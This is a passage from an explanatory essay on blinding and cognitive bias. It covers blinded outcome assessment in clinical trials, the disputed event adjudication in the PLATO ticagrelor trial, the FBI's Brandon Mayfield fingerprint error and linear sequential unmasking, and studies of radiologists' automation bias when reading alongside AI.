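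Poor reporting can also hide a real effect, because a comparison between trials depends on knowing which ones were blinded. Kahan, Rehal and Cro (2015), in *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials*, examined 258 trials from four leading medical journals and found that reports of trials with unblinded patients or staff often didn't describe how outcomes were assessed. Moustgaard and colleagues had to infer the blinding of many trials. If a drug trial used a placebo and was described as double blind, they counted patients, clinicians and assessors as blinded unless the report stated otherwise. They wrote to the researchers behind 54 trials and heard back from 28. They planned to repeat the analysis with only the trials whose blinding status was certain, but there were too few.

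Errors of this kind pull the ratio towards 1, because each group then contains some trials that belong in the other. If a third of the trials in each group were misclassified, only roughly a third of the true difference would remain on the logarithmic scale that these studies use. A ratio of 0.64 would become 0.64 to the power of one third, or about 0.86, which only just reaches the edge of the 2020 interval. That many errors seems unlikely, but a smaller number could have helped to hide a modest bias.

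Studies that rely on other reviewers' ratings face a larger risk. In *Assessing risk of bias judgments for blinding of outcome assessors*, Barcot, Dosenovic and colleagues checked 8,656 Cochrane judgements about assessor blinding and found that 22% did not follow Cochrane's handbook. The most common error was to rate a trial as low risk when its report gave too little information to tell. Moustgaard and colleagues used such ratings only to find suitable meta-analyses, and then had two people read each trial's report. An earlier study, *Association Between Risk-of-Bias Assessments and Results of Randomized Trials in Cochrane Reviews*, relied on the ratings for its analysis and acknowledges that errors in them may have diluted its estimates.

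*Confounding* is harder to rule out. Trials that blind their assessors differ from other trials in many ways. In the 2020 data, they had three times the odds of properly concealing the next patient's treatment from the staff who enrolled patients. Adjusting separately for this, missing data and trial size made little difference. Moustgaard and colleagues also point out that poor methods tend to go together, so confounding should normally make the effect of blinding look larger. It could hide a bias only if something worked in the opposite direction. For example, unblinded trials might more often test treatments under everyday conditions, where they work less well. The assessors' exaggeration could then offset the smaller true benefit, and the two kinds of trial would report similar results.

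Finally, the studies examined different kinds of trial. In the 2012 review, about 70% of the trials tested surgery or another procedure, and most outcomes were highly subjective. The 2020 comparison of assessors classed even heart rate and lung function as subjective. Only eight of its 46 meta-analyses had outcomes that needed a great deal of judgement, and the interval for those eight, 0.75 to 1.63, is wide enough to include a considerable bias.

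I think trials that use both blinded and unblinded assessors are better evidence on whether knowing the treatment changes a judgement, because they compare judgements of the same patients. They are a poor guide to the average bias across medicine, since few trials use both and those that do are unusual. The 36% figure is most relevant to a trial in which a doctor who favours a treatment judges a loosely defined outcome.

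Later studies suggest that the bias is real but don't settle its size. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (2023) combined comparisons between trials with comparisons within trials. The comparisons between trials, which covered 1,579 trials with yes-or-no outcomes, suggest that unblinded assessors may exaggerate benefits. The paper rates the certainty of that evidence as low and the certainty of the evidence from within trials as moderate.

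*Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* (2024) looked at side effects instead of benefits, so it does not directly repeat the 2020 study. In 20 meta-analyses, the ratio of odds ratios for trials with unblinded patients was 0.68, with an interval of 0.53 to 0.88, so drugs looked safer when patients knew what they were taking. The study matched trials by type of drug, dose and control treatment, but confounding is still possible because it compared different trials.

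### When the treatment gives itself away

All these comparisons assume that blinded assessors don't know which treatment each patient received. But patients may mention their treatment during an interview, or its effects may reveal it. Cyclophosphamide, for example, can cause hair loss, which a neurologist would notice. Hróbjartsson and colleagues excluded some trials because X-rays showed ceramic material that only treated patients had received. Similarly, people assessing a proof may recognise from its style that an AI system wrote it.

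Trial teams have found ways to block such cues. In two angina trials, an assistant interviewed the patients and a cardiologist graded the answers without meeting them. In a trial of fluids given during surgery, two surgeons judged complications from medical records with the revealing passages removed. Another team digitally altered X-rays of hip fractures to hide the type of implant, and surgeons could still rate the images reliably. But many teams do not explain what they did. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* covered 52 trials, 18 of which relied on ratings by an assessor. All 18 reported that the assessors were blinded, but five did not explain how they kept them blinded.

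In the 2012 review, the gap between blinded and unblinded assessors was larger in the six trials whose blinding may have failed (ratio of odds ratios 0.40) than in the 15 where it had probably worked (0.81). A leak should have the opposite effect, because it should make blinded assessors judge more like unblinded ones. Chance could explain the result, or the treatments that are hardest to disguise may also be the ones doctors feel most strongly about. The result also weakens the case for a large average bias, because the interval for the 15 better-blinded trials, 0.50 to 1.33, includes 1, the value for no bias.

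A team can test for leaks by asking the assessors to guess each patient's treatment. With two groups of equal size, an assessor who knows nothing should be right about half the time. But a higher score does not prove a leak if the drug works. Suppose that 70 of 100 patients improve on a drug and 40 of 100 on a placebo. An assessor who sees no side effects and hears no hints could guess "drug" for everyone who improved and "placebo" for everyone else. That gives 70 correct guesses in the first group and 60 in the second, or 65% overall. The score is above 50% because the drug worked, and the guesses did not bias anyone's judgement of the outcome.

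Teams can reduce this ambiguity by asking assessors for their guesses early, before the drug has had time to work. An assessor who already guesses well must be using some cue other than the drug's benefit. Teams can also ask for the reason behind each guess, since "the patient felt sick after every dose" suggests that the blinding failed, while "the patient got better" may not. Neither method is perfect, because side effects can appear late and assessors do not always know what influenced them.

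Among patients in the Canadian trial who had received either plasma exchange or the placebo, those who guessed their treatment correctly did not differ significantly from the others in how soon treatment failed or in how many improved. This gives no sign that patients' beliefs affected the results, but with so few patients the trial could easily have missed a modest effect.

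## Committees that classify heart attacks without knowing the treatment: the PLATO trial

Patients in a large heart trial are treated at many hospitals, whose doctors may disagree about what counts as a heart attack. Companies that run such trials therefore often send the files to an endpoint adjudication committee, a central panel that classifies every event by the same definitions without knowing which treatment the patient received. This usually makes little difference to the result, but it made a large difference in PLATO, a trial of the heart drug ticagrelor, and critics have argued for more than a decade about why.

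PLATO enrolled 18,624 patients in 43 countries between 2006 and 2008. All had acute coronary syndrome, a group of conditions in which the heart's blood supply suddenly falls. Half received ticagrelor, made by AstraZeneca, and half the older drug clopidogrel. Both drugs stop platelets from forming clots. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking which drug. The primary endpoint, the outcome that would decide the trial, was a heart attack, a stroke or a death from vascular causes.

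### From the hospital to the verdict

Suppose a patient in Poland goes to hospital with chest pain three months after joining the trial. The doctor suspects a heart attack and reports it. A coordinator collects the evidence, such as heart tracings, the discharge letter and blood tests for proteins that damaged heart muscle releases, and removes details that could reveal the treatment. In a trial like PLATO the file should not name the drug, but it can still contain clues. Ticagrelor causes more bleeding and breathlessness than clopidogrel, so a note that the patient has been short of breath since the first tablet suggests ticagrelor. The coordinator cannot always delete the note, because breathlessness can also be a symptom of a heart attack.

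Two doctors on the committee then usually read the file separately, and each records a verdict. They follow a charter that sets out in advance the committee's procedures and definitions, such as how far a blood test result must rise. The verdict stands if they agree; otherwise they discuss the case or pass it to a third reviewer or the full committee. PLATO's reviewers chose from a list of codes that included heart attack, recurrent ischaemia (a renewed shortage of blood to the heart) and "no event".

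The committee also looked for heart attacks that hospitals had not reported. Mahaffey, Held and colleagues (2014), in *Ticagrelor Effects on Myocardial Infarction and the Impact of Event Adjudication*, explain that certain blood test results triggered a review even without a report. According to Serebruany, Ziai and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Central Event Adjudication on the PLATO Trial Results*, the committee could ask a hospital to register such an event, but the hospital registered it only if the local doctor agreed.

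AstraZeneca's *Clinical Overview* (2009), a summary for regulators, reports that nearly 10,000 events piled up because there were too few reviewers. The committee grew to more than 50 people, which may have made its judgements less consistent. Before unblinding, it classified a random sample of over 5% of events again, and AstraZeneca reports that the verdicts on efficacy agreed. This agreement gives some protection against carelessness but less against bias, because assessors who hope for the same result can agree closely and still be wrong in the same direction.

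### How the committee changed the count

The paper by Mahaffey and colleagues, who include the trial's own investigators, compares the hospitals' verdicts with the committee's. *Doubts over landmark heart drug trial* (Doshi, 2024), an investigation for the medical journal *The BMJ* that used records from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), makes the same comparison. The last column shows the ticagrelor figure divided by the clopidogrel figure, adjusted for the slightly different sizes of the two groups.

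| What was counted | Ticagrelor | Clopidogrel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a heart attack, according to hospitals (Doshi) | 504 | 548 | 0.92 |
| Patients with a heart attack, according to the committee (Doshi) | 504 | 593 | 0.85 |
| Heart attacks, according to hospitals (Mahaffey and colleagues) | 580 | 618 | 0.93 |
| Heart attacks, according to the committee (Mahaffey and colleagues) | 610 | 689 | 0.88 |

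In Doshi's figures, the committee added 45 patients to the count of those who had heart attacks in the clopidogrel group and none in the ticagrelor group. In the investigators' figures, it added 71 heart attacks in the clopidogrel group and 30 in the ticagrelor group. The figures probably differ because one patient can have several heart attacks. In both sets of figures, the committee's net additions made ticagrelor look better.

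Mahaffey and colleagues report the effect as a hazard ratio, which compares how quickly events occur in the two groups. The ratio was 0.84 using the committee's classifications (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.95) and 0.88 using the hospitals' (0.78 to 1.00). They call the results similar, although the second just missed statistical significance. Neither set of hospital counts in the table gives a ratio as low as 0.88, so their analysis may have used a slightly different set of events.

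The committee made a larger difference to the primary endpoint. With its verdicts, 864 ticagrelor patients and 1,014 clopidogrel patients had an event, giving a hazard ratio of 0.84 and a p-value of 0.0003. With the hospitals' verdicts, according to the FDA reviews that Serebruany and colleagues cite, the hazard ratio was 0.92 and the p-value 0.095, so PLATO would not have shown that ticagrelor was better.

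### Could an unbiased committee have done this?

A committee that doesn't know the treatment can still change the heart attack counts in the two groups by different amounts. If ticagrelor prevents heart attacks, the clopidogrel group will have more missed ones for the committee to find. This explains only part of the imbalance. If the true ratio of heart attacks on ticagrelor to those on clopidogrel were 0.85, the 101 that the committee added would split about 46 to 55, but the actual split was 30 to 71.

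Removing false reports of heart attacks also keeps a real effect from looking smaller than it is. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 patients on the old drug have a heart attack, compared with 80 on the new one, a ratio of 0.80. If hospitals miss a tenth of the attacks in both groups, they count 90 and 72, and the ratio is still 0.80. If they also report 30 false attacks in each group, they count 120 and 102, and the ratio rises to 0.85. A committee that rejects the false reports brings the ratio back to 0.80.

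These two mechanisms would account for PLATO's totals exactly only if the hospitals had missed about half of all real heart attacks and reported nearly 290 false ones in each group, which seems too many. But chance must also have played some part, since the 101 added attacks are the net result of verdicts the committee changed in both directions.

Serebruany and colleagues examined the individual changes, using a database they obtained from the FDA through a lawsuit. The committee and the hospital differed on 211 of the 1,878 primary endpoint events. The committee's decision favoured ticagrelor in 139 of these cases and clopidogrel in 72. The paper puts the odds of this happening by chance at one in 485 trillion, which is far too extreme. If each change were equally likely to favour either drug, a split this uneven would occur about once in 200,000 trials. The paper also gives two confidence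 intervals that do not contain their own estimates.

A 1-in-200,000 split is still hard to attribute to chance alone, though a drug that works would make the split somewhat uneven. Other figures in the same paper suggest that the committee did not favour ticagrelor in general. Across all 10,704 events, 2,706 changes favoured ticagrelor and 2,535 favoured clopidogrel. The verdicts on bleeding, ticagrelor's main weakness, were also nearly balanced.

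### The charges and the replies

Victor Serebruany, a platelet specialist at Johns Hopkins University, has criticised PLATO since 2010. In 2012 he sued AstraZeneca as a whistleblower, accusing the company of giving the government false data. His lawsuit alleged that the committee had added 45 heart attacks to one group and none to the other, and Doshi confirmed those numbers.

Doshi also found 20 deaths whose cause remained in "major" dispute within the committee. Seventeen were in the clopidogrel group and three in the ticagrelor group. The committee recorded a final cause for each, and in six cases this changed whether the death counted towards the primary endpoint, each time in ticagrelor's favour. Even allowing for the higher number of deaths in the clopidogrel group (506, compared with 399), at least 17 of the 20 disputed deaths would fall in that group by chance in fewer than one trial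 in 100.

Doshi writes that the disparity raises the possibility of unblinding. Nobody has shown that unblinding occurred, and Serebruany and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof. The critics could also see the treatment labels while they searched for anomalies, and they had many patterns to choose from, much like a physicist who tunes cuts while looking at the result. Their findings justify an independent re-adjudication with the labels hidden, but do not show what the result would be.

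Serebruany and colleagues suggest another possibility, that the committee received thorough files for clopidogrel events and incomplete ones for ticagrelor events. This would bias the verdicts even if every reviewer was perfectly blinded, but the paper offers no direct evidence that it happened. Serebruany and colleagues also object that AstraZeneca knew who the committee members were and may have helped choose them.

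Serebruany and colleagues concede that biased classification cannot explain ticagrelor's lower death rate from all causes, because that count does not depend on why a patient died. The critics therefore question the death records. An investigator at one site in South East Asia was almost certain that none of its patients had died, yet the FDA's data list four deaths there. Doshi also found that the main PLATO paper, in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, left out 45 deaths discovered after patients had withdrawn consent. The journal did not dispute the omission, but its editor doubted that a correction would change medical practice. AstraZeneca had already tested how much missing information mattered. In an analysis where all but five of the 18,624 patients were known to be alive or dead, the hazard ratio for death was 0.81, compared with 0.78 in the main analysis.

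The trial's leaders have rejected the criticism for years. They accused their critics of picking convenient figures. In *No misrepresentation of vital status follow-up in PLATO*, Wallentin, Becker and colleagues (2014) argued that predefined analyses guaranteed the integrity of the results. When Doshi asked about the committee's verdicts, neither the committee's two chairs nor the trial's two chairs replied, and AstraZeneca said it had "nothing to add" to an earlier statement.

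Thomas Marciniak, the FDA medical officer who examined AstraZeneca's second application for ticagrelor, recommended against approval and called the submission the least complete he had seen. The director of his division responded forcefully to his comments, according to Pharmaceutical Approvals Monthly's *Brilinta Review Sparks War Of Words Between FDA Cardio-Renal Division's Marciniak, Stockbridge*. The FDA approved ticagrelor in 2011. Its *Approval Package for NDA 22-433/S015* (2015) still describes the drug as superior to clopidogrel for at least the first 12 months after acute coronary syndrome.

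The US Department of Justice opened an investigation in 2013 and closed it in 2014. A spokesperson told Doshi that the allegations "lacked sufficient merit" for the government to join Serebruany's lawsuit. This is evidence against fraud, but the department did not say that anyone had re-examined the committee's verdicts.

Several later trials failed to confirm ticagrelor's advantage. Eric Bates, a co-author of the US treatment guidelines, thinks that better care has since reduced the risk that either drug can prevent. Those trials therefore cannot settle whether PLATO's committee was biased.

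### Events that never reach the committee

Even a careful committee cannot classify a heart attack that nobody detects or reports, or recover details that the hospital left out of the file. PLATO's critics suspect that reporting depended on who monitored the hospitals. AstraZeneca's own staff monitored most of them, but outside contractors did all the monitoring in Georgia, Israel, Russia and the United States, where ticagrelor did worse than clopidogrel. In the United States, the hazard ratio for the primary endpoint was 1.27, compared with 0.81 in all other countries combined.

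The US interval, 0.92 to 1.75, includes 1, so ticagrelor may not really have been worse there. *Clinical Overview* attributes the result to chance, the higher doses of aspirin that American doctors prescribed, or both. A later statistical paper found no reason to blame the monitoring. Doshi discovered that its lead author had been AstraZeneca's chief statistician, which the paper did not disclose. Doshi also found that the paper never compared all the company-monitored sites with all the others. The lead author replied that such a comparison "makes absolutely no sense".

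Trials can reduce their dependence on hospital reports by searching the data for signs of an event. In some, a program checks for a fall in haemoglobin of at least 3 grams per decilitre, which suggests serious bleeding, and sends the hospital a request for documents when it finds one. PLATO's blood test triggers served a similar purpose but worked only if the hospital had done the test.

### Are committees worth the cost?

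Having doctors read 10,000 files is expensive, and for most trials the benefit is hard to detect. The Cochrane review *Comparison of central adjudication of outcomes and onsite outcome assessment* (Ndounga Diakou, Trinquart and colleagues, 2016) analysed 47 trials in which both a committee and the local doctors had judged a subjective yes-or-no outcome. On average, the estimated treatment effect was the same whether it was based on the committee's verdicts or the local doctors' (ratio of odds ratios 1.00). A comparison of 15 stroke trials with 69,560 participants gave the same result.

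A committee can still matter in a particular trial, even though the average is 1.00. In PLATO, the ratio of the two hazard ratios for the primary endpoint, 0.84 and 0.92, is about 0.91. Ndounga Diakou and colleagues also found that the effect of adjudication varied with whether the local doctors were blinded and how events reached the committee (p = 0.03). They conclude that committees may be most useful where local doctors know the treatment and could easily misclassify an outcome. Even then, a committee that classifies every file correctly can produce a biased result if an unblinded doctor reports every doubtful heart attack in the control group but not in the treated group.

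In a double-blind trial with clear outcomes, a team could save money by having the committee adjudicate a random sample first and continuing only if the committee often disagrees with the hospitals. Either way, the team should publish the results from both the committee's and the hospitals' verdicts, as the Dark Energy Survey did for its two galaxy samples, so that readers can see how much the result depends on the committee.

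### Locking the database

Adjudication settles what happened to each patient, but the team still has to choose how to analyse the results. Drug trials normally freeze that choice in four steps:

1. Statisticians write a statistical analysis plan, which defines the main comparison, the subgroups and the treatment of missing data.
2. Staff review the data without the treatment labels. They correct impossible dates, chase missing records and decide which patients broke the trial's rules.
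3. The team locks the database, so nobody can change an entry without a formal, recorded procedure.
4. Whoever holds the treatment codes releases them, and the statisticians run the planned analysis.

The committee has to finish classifying events before the trial database is locked. In PLATO, it did not settle many events from 2007 and 2008 until 2009. Serebruany and colleagues call the delay unexplained, although AstraZeneca had disclosed the backlog. Their figures give little reason to think that late unblinding helped ticagrelor. Of the classifications the committee changed, 55% favoured ticagrelor in 2007 and 2008, compared with 51% in 2009.

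PLATO also shows that a team can add to its analysis after locking the database. The plan listed 29 patient categories for subgroup analysis, and AstraZeneca discloses that it added three more after the lock. It ran 34 tests in all of whether ticagrelor's effect differed between subgroups, without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, 34 tests produce 1.7 false alarms on average. The difference between world regions, which led to the argument over aspirin, had a p-value of 0.045 and could easily have been a false alarm.

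### Writing the conclusions before breaking the code

Researchers can interpret the same numbers differently depending on which treatment they favour, even after the database is locked. The Finnish surgeon Teppo Järvinen and his colleagues developed blinded interpretation to prevent this. The statistician gives the researchers the results with the two groups labelled only A and B. The researchers write one interpretation that assumes A is the treatment and another that assumes A is the control. They sign both before anyone breaks the code. Järvinen's group used the method in a trial, published in 2013, that compared keyhole surgery for torn knee cartilage with a sham operation.

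Suppose group A scores 3 points better on a 100-point scale of knee function, with a confidence interval from −1 to 7. Hopeful authors might call the result promising if A had the surgery, but say that the groups did not differ if A had the sham. Writing both versions side by side makes this double standard obvious, and the authors have to choose one rule for both, such as treating a difference below 10 points as too small to matter.

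Interpreting results with the drugs labelled A and B works only if the results do not reveal which drug is which. In PLATO, ticagrelor caused more breathlessness, so a table of side effects would have identified it, and the investigators would have had to interpret the main outcome before seeing that table. They could also have asked how they would explain a region where one drug did unexpectedly badly. AstraZeneca already knew that the US result was unfavourable to ticagrelor when it proposed the aspirin explanation. With the labels still in place, the investigators would have had to decide whether they would accept the same explanation if clopidogrel had done badly in the US.

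## Recording a judgement before seeing the other answer: fingerprint examiners and radiologists

Järvinen's researchers could finish their interpretation before they learned which group had received the treatment. Fingerprint examiners can't stay blinded for that long, because their job is to compare a print from a crime scene with a suspect's print. Radiologists who use AI also have to see its answer at some point. But both can record their own judgement before they see the suspect's print or the AI's answer.

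### Brandon Mayfield

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed almost 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and asked other countries for help. The FBI searched a database of millions of prints, and the computer returned the 20 most similar. One belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. An FBI examiner named Green concluded that Mayfield had left the print on the bag, and a second examiner and a unit chief agreed.

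The FBI arrested Mayfield on 6 May. On 19 May a court-appointed expert also attributed the print to him. The same day, the Spanish police told the FBI that the print belonged to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud. The court released Mayfield after two weeks in custody.

*A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General (OIG), examines the error. Examiners rely mainly on minutiae, the points where a ridge of skin ends or splits in two. Before he saw Mayfield's print, Green marked seven of these points on the Madrid print for the computer search. While comparing the two prints, he changed five of them. He re-marked three splits as endings and one ending as a split, and he moved another point down by one ridge. All five changes made the Madrid print look more like Mayfield's. Daoud's print later showed that four of the five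 original markings had been right.

Green also found similarities that did not exist. By coincidence, as many as ten minutiae on Mayfield's finger lie in much the same positions as on Daoud's, but Green's chart listed 15. The other five have no counterpart on Daoud's finger, and the OIG found little or no support for them in the Madrid print. The OIG calls this circular reasoning, because the examiner uses the clear print to decide what the blurred one shows and then counts the result as a similarity between the two.

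Green told the investigators that when he compared prints, he always ignored the points he had marked for the computer and looked at the print afresh. He therefore never had to ask why his first reading had been wrong. The FBI did not require a record of that first reading, and the seven points were on record only because the computer search required them.

Such a record might not have prevented the mistake. The ten genuine similarities would still have been there, and they were not just bad luck, because the computer is designed to find the closest prints in the database even when the right person is not in it. Ken Smith, an examiner who spent 14 years on a board that investigated complaints about wrong identifications, told the OIG that he had seen 25 to 30 of them and that all but one began with a computer search. The FBI examiners also explained away a whole section of the Madrid print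 that did not fit Mayfield's, supposing that it came from a second touch.

The people who checked Green's work knew his conclusion. The OIG found no compelling evidence that this had influenced the second FBI examiner, partly because the court's expert, who was under no pressure from FBI colleagues, had made the same mistake. But the court had appointed this expert to review the FBI's identification, so he knew the conclusion too. He later said that after he found eight matching points, his mind "shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification".

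### Linear sequential unmasking

Forensic scientists had a remedy for circular reasoning within a few years. In *Sequential Unmasking*, Krane, Ford and colleagues (2008) proposed that DNA analysts interpret the crime scene sample before seeing the suspect's profile. The analysts could revise their interpretation afterwards as often as they liked, provided they documented the changes.

Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, thought this too permissive, because documenting a biased change makes it visible but does not prevent it. Their version, linear sequential unmasking, also limits the changes. For a fingerprint, it works as follows:

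1. The examiner sees only the crime-scene print and marks its features.
2. The examiner records how certain each judgement is, for example with green for certain, yellow for less certain and red for questionable.
3. The examiner receives the suspect's print, as late in the process as possible.
4. The examiner compares the two and may revise the original markings, but only within set limits. Every revision goes on record.

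If the second step produces many uncertain judgements, the laboratory can have several examiners mark the print independently and agree on a common reading before any of them sees the suspect's print.

Dror and colleagues suggest three ways to limit revisions. A laboratory could cap the number of revisions, perhaps as a share of all the markings. It could let examiners add features but not delete any. Or it could let them freely revise judgements they had called uncertain, but either forbid changes to those they had called certain or require a blind review by a colleague first.

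In the Mayfield case, these limits would have blocked different changes. A ban on deletions would have stopped Green from reinterpreting his original points, but he could still have added the five that did not exist. A cap of, say, a quarter of the markings would have blocked most changes of both kinds. The effect of the third option depends on how certain Green would have said he was, which nobody can know. If he had marked all seven points as doubtful, he could have changed all of them. This rule therefore gives examiners a reason to understate their confidence, and a laboratory would have to check whether judgements marked "certain" are right more often than the others.

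Later work extended the method to other kinds of evidence. *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) provides a worksheet that helps laboratories use it in casework.

### How often examiners change their markings

Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in latent fingerprint examiners’ markup between Analysis and Comparison*, measured how much examiners revise their markings after seeing the second print. They gave 170 practising examiners 22 pairs of prints each. Both prints came from the same finger in 17 pairs and from different fingers in five, but the examiners did not know these proportions. Software first showed them the crime-scene print alone and recorded their markings. It then showed the comparison print and logged every change they made.

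| Pair and conclusion | Comparisons | Examiner added or deleted minutiae | Minutiae added, as a share of those first marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same finger, identified | 1,695 | 90.3% | 21.1% |
| Same finger, inconclusive | 554 | 55.8% | 14.4% |
| Same finger, wrongly excluded | 130 | 40.8% | 8.5% |
| Different fingers, wrongly identified | 1 | 100% | 76.5% |
| Different fingers, inconclusive | 150 | 23.3% | 5.1% |
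| Different fingers, excluded | 427 | 28.1% | 4.6% |

Examiners changed their markings in nine out of ten correct identifications, including many they rated very easy. They often changed minutiae even in areas they had labelled clear, where they were supposed to be certain of every one. A panel reviewed a small sample and found most of the changes reasonable. For instance, an examiner might have noticed a feature at first but thought it too blurred to mark. Occasionally, however, an examiner had marked something that nobody could have seen in the crime-scene print without looking at the other print.

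The single wrong identification resembled the Mayfield case. The examiner first marked 17 minutiae. After seeing the comparison print, the examiner deleted 16, moved the other one, added 13 new ones, and rated the comparison as easy. None of the ten other examiners who judged the same pair made an identification.

Ulery and colleagues found that large revisions are not a reliable warning of error, since some examiners revised just as heavily and were right. A laboratory that investigated every identification in which the minutiae changed would have looked into about 1,530 correct ones to find the single wrong one. An examiner's unusually high rate of revision may be a better warning. The examiner who made the mistake kept none of the original minutiae in 16 of 22 comparisons and deleted 7.5 per comparison, while the median examiner deleted 0.7. Ulery and colleagues suggest that laboratories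 look for people with such high rates, but with only one error in the study, nobody can say how many mistakes this would catch.

Examiners who revise little can also be wrong. Those who wrongly excluded a matching print had revised much less than those who identified it. They may have stuck too closely to their first reading, or found no area where the prints seemed to correspond and so had nothing to revise.

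A change after the reveal also does not prove that the second print caused it, since people sometimes change their minds when they look again. In an earlier study by the same group, examiners who judged the same prints again within hours or days changed 33% of their verdicts that a print was good enough to rule a person out but not to identify anyone. Comparing matching and non-matching pairs gives a better idea of the second print's influence. In the 2014 study, examiners changed that verdict in 30.9% of cases when the second print came from the same finger, and in 6.4% when it did not. So seeing the second print affected how they read the first, but in these cases it mostly moved them towards the correct answer.

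### What examiners object to

Some examiners reject any fixed order and prefer to go back and forth between the two prints, because a clear print can show them where to look in a blurred one. The table gives this view some support, since most revisions accompanied correct answers. Dror himself wrote in 2009 that a ban on all re-analysis might throw "the baby out with the bathwater". His 2015 proposal is a compromise that keeps the first reading independent but still lets examiners learn from the second print.

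The OIG's follow-up, *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011), reports that FBI examiners now have to analyse and document a crime-scene print before they look at any known print, and must separately record anything new they later rely on. In some cases, including those that rest on a single identification, another examiner checks the result blind. But the rules do not limit how much an examiner may change the original analysis, so they are closer to the 2008 proposal than to linear sequential unmasking.

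This procedure makes circular reasoning easier to detect, provided that somebody checks the log, but does not eliminate it. The software in the study by Ulery and colleagues enforced the same order, and one examiner still replaced nearly all of the original markings and reached a false conclusion. Two FBI unit chiefs, one of whom had approved the Mayfield identification, therefore overstated the benefit when they told the OIG that the procedure eliminates circular reasoning.

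The unit chiefs also wanted to keep the written procedures short enough to use, so they put some of the OIG's recommendations into training materials instead. One training slide advises examiners to reconsider a match if they have to explain away most of the print to reach it. The OIG would have preferred the warnings about bias to be in the procedures, which examiners are more likely to consult, but it accepted this solution.

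Detailed marking takes time and may also alter examiners' conclusions. When Ulery and colleagues required it, examiners identified 26% of the matching prints that they had at first thought too poor for identification. In the earlier study, which required no marking, examiners identified only 1.8% of such prints. The gap was nearly as large when the researchers compared only the pairs used in both studies. Marking one corresponding feature after another may persuade an examiner that the prints match. These prints did match, and in nearly every case at least one other examiner reached the same conclusion. With a misleading pair like Mayfield's and Daoud's, the same process could reinforce a mistake.

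The marks an examiner leaves out can be misleading too. Many examiners learned to mark prints for computer searches, and some software companies discourage them from marking certain areas. Others mark just enough to show that a print is usable. When examiners in either group add marks later, the additions look like revisions, although the examiners may have seen those features from the start. A log of revisions is therefore only useful if everyone follows the same instructions for the first marking.

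### Radiologists who see the AI's answer

Radiologists can use AI concurrently or sequentially. In concurrent reading, they see the scan and the AI's output together. In sequential reading, they study the scan alone, record a finding, then see the AI's output and may revise the finding. Sequential reading corresponds to the first and third steps of linear sequential unmasking, but usually doesn't limit revisions.

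Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, showed how strongly an AI's suggestion can influence a radiologist's judgement. They asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms after telling them that an AI system would suggest a category for each. In the main part of the experiment, the suggestion was wrong for 12 of the 40 mammograms. When it was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced chose correctly in about 20% of cases, the moderately experienced in 25%, and the most experienced in 46%.

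We cannot tell from these percentages alone how many of the mistakes the radiologists would have made anyway. Sequential reading can help. Suppose an AI system misses a fracture in each of 100 X-rays, and the radiologist's final reports miss 40 of them. If the radiologist saw the AI's output from the start, we know only that both missed those 40. If the radiologist recorded a judgement first, we might find that they had seen the fracture in 15 of the 40 and withdrew the finding after seeing the AI's output, and had missed the other 25 from the beginning.

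The 15 are evidence of anchoring, which better training or a limit on revisions might reduce. To be sure that anchoring caused them, researchers would need a group that looks at each X-ray twice without AI, since some radiologists would change their minds on a second look anyway. The 25 are correlated errors, because the radiologist and the AI missed the same fractures independently. Changing the order would not prevent these, so the hospital would need a second reader or an AI system that makes different mistakes.

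Fogliato and colleagues (2022) compared the two orders directly in *Who Goes First?*, an experiment with 19 veterinary radiologists who looked for abnormalities in X-rays of animals. Those who had to record a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. They also found the AI less useful, and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Recording an answer first did not make them slower. The experiment was small, however, and included only vets.

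A larger trial compared the two orders with doctors diagnosing difficult cases rather than with radiologists. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 clinicians to different ways of working with a chatbot. Those who saw its opinion first scored 85% on average, and those who gave their own opinion first scored 82%. With conventional resources such as medical websites, clinicians scored 75%. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, so the trial does not show that either is more accurate. The chatbot alone scored 90%, so ignoring its advice would probably make clinicians less accurate.

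### Clinging to a first judgement

People who have written down an answer may defend it. The FBI laboratory did so in April 2004, when the Spanish police reported that Mayfield's print did not match. Two days later, before asking for their reasons, the laboratory replied that it was "absolutely confident". The OIG blames this mainly on the similarity of the prints and on overconfidence in the FBI's examiners. By then the examiners had also learned that Mayfield was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist. One admitted that they might have been more sceptical about the match if the suspect had lacked these characteristics.

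The fingerprint study suggests the opposite. Its examiners had recorded their markings only minutes before, yet all of them revised some. This may be because a marking only describes one detail, so an examiner can correct it without admitting to a wrong conclusion. Withdrawing a diagnosis or an identification is probably harder. Neither study tested this explanation, but if it is right, people should record the details they see before they record a verdict.

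Radiologists can also give AI too little weight even when they haven't first committed to an answer. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) found that radiologists underweighted an AI system's predictions compared with their own information. The radiologists also treated the two as independent, although the AI had analysed the same X-ray. Seeing the predictions did not always make them more accurate. Dratsch and colleagues found that radiologists gave AI too much weight, so we can't assume that radiologists in general err in either direction.

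Whether clinging to a recorded judgement does harm depends on who is more often right. Suppose a radiologist answers a yes-or-no question about 100 scans and gets 20 wrong, while an AI system gets 10 wrong, and four of the scans are ones they both get wrong. They disagree about 22 scans, and the AI is right about 16 of those and the radiologist about six.

| What the radiologist does after a disagreement | Final errors in 100 scans |
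|---|---|
| Always keeps the first answer | 20 |
| Switches half the time, whoever is right | 15 |
| Always adopts the AI's answer | 10 |
| Switches only when the AI is right | 4 |

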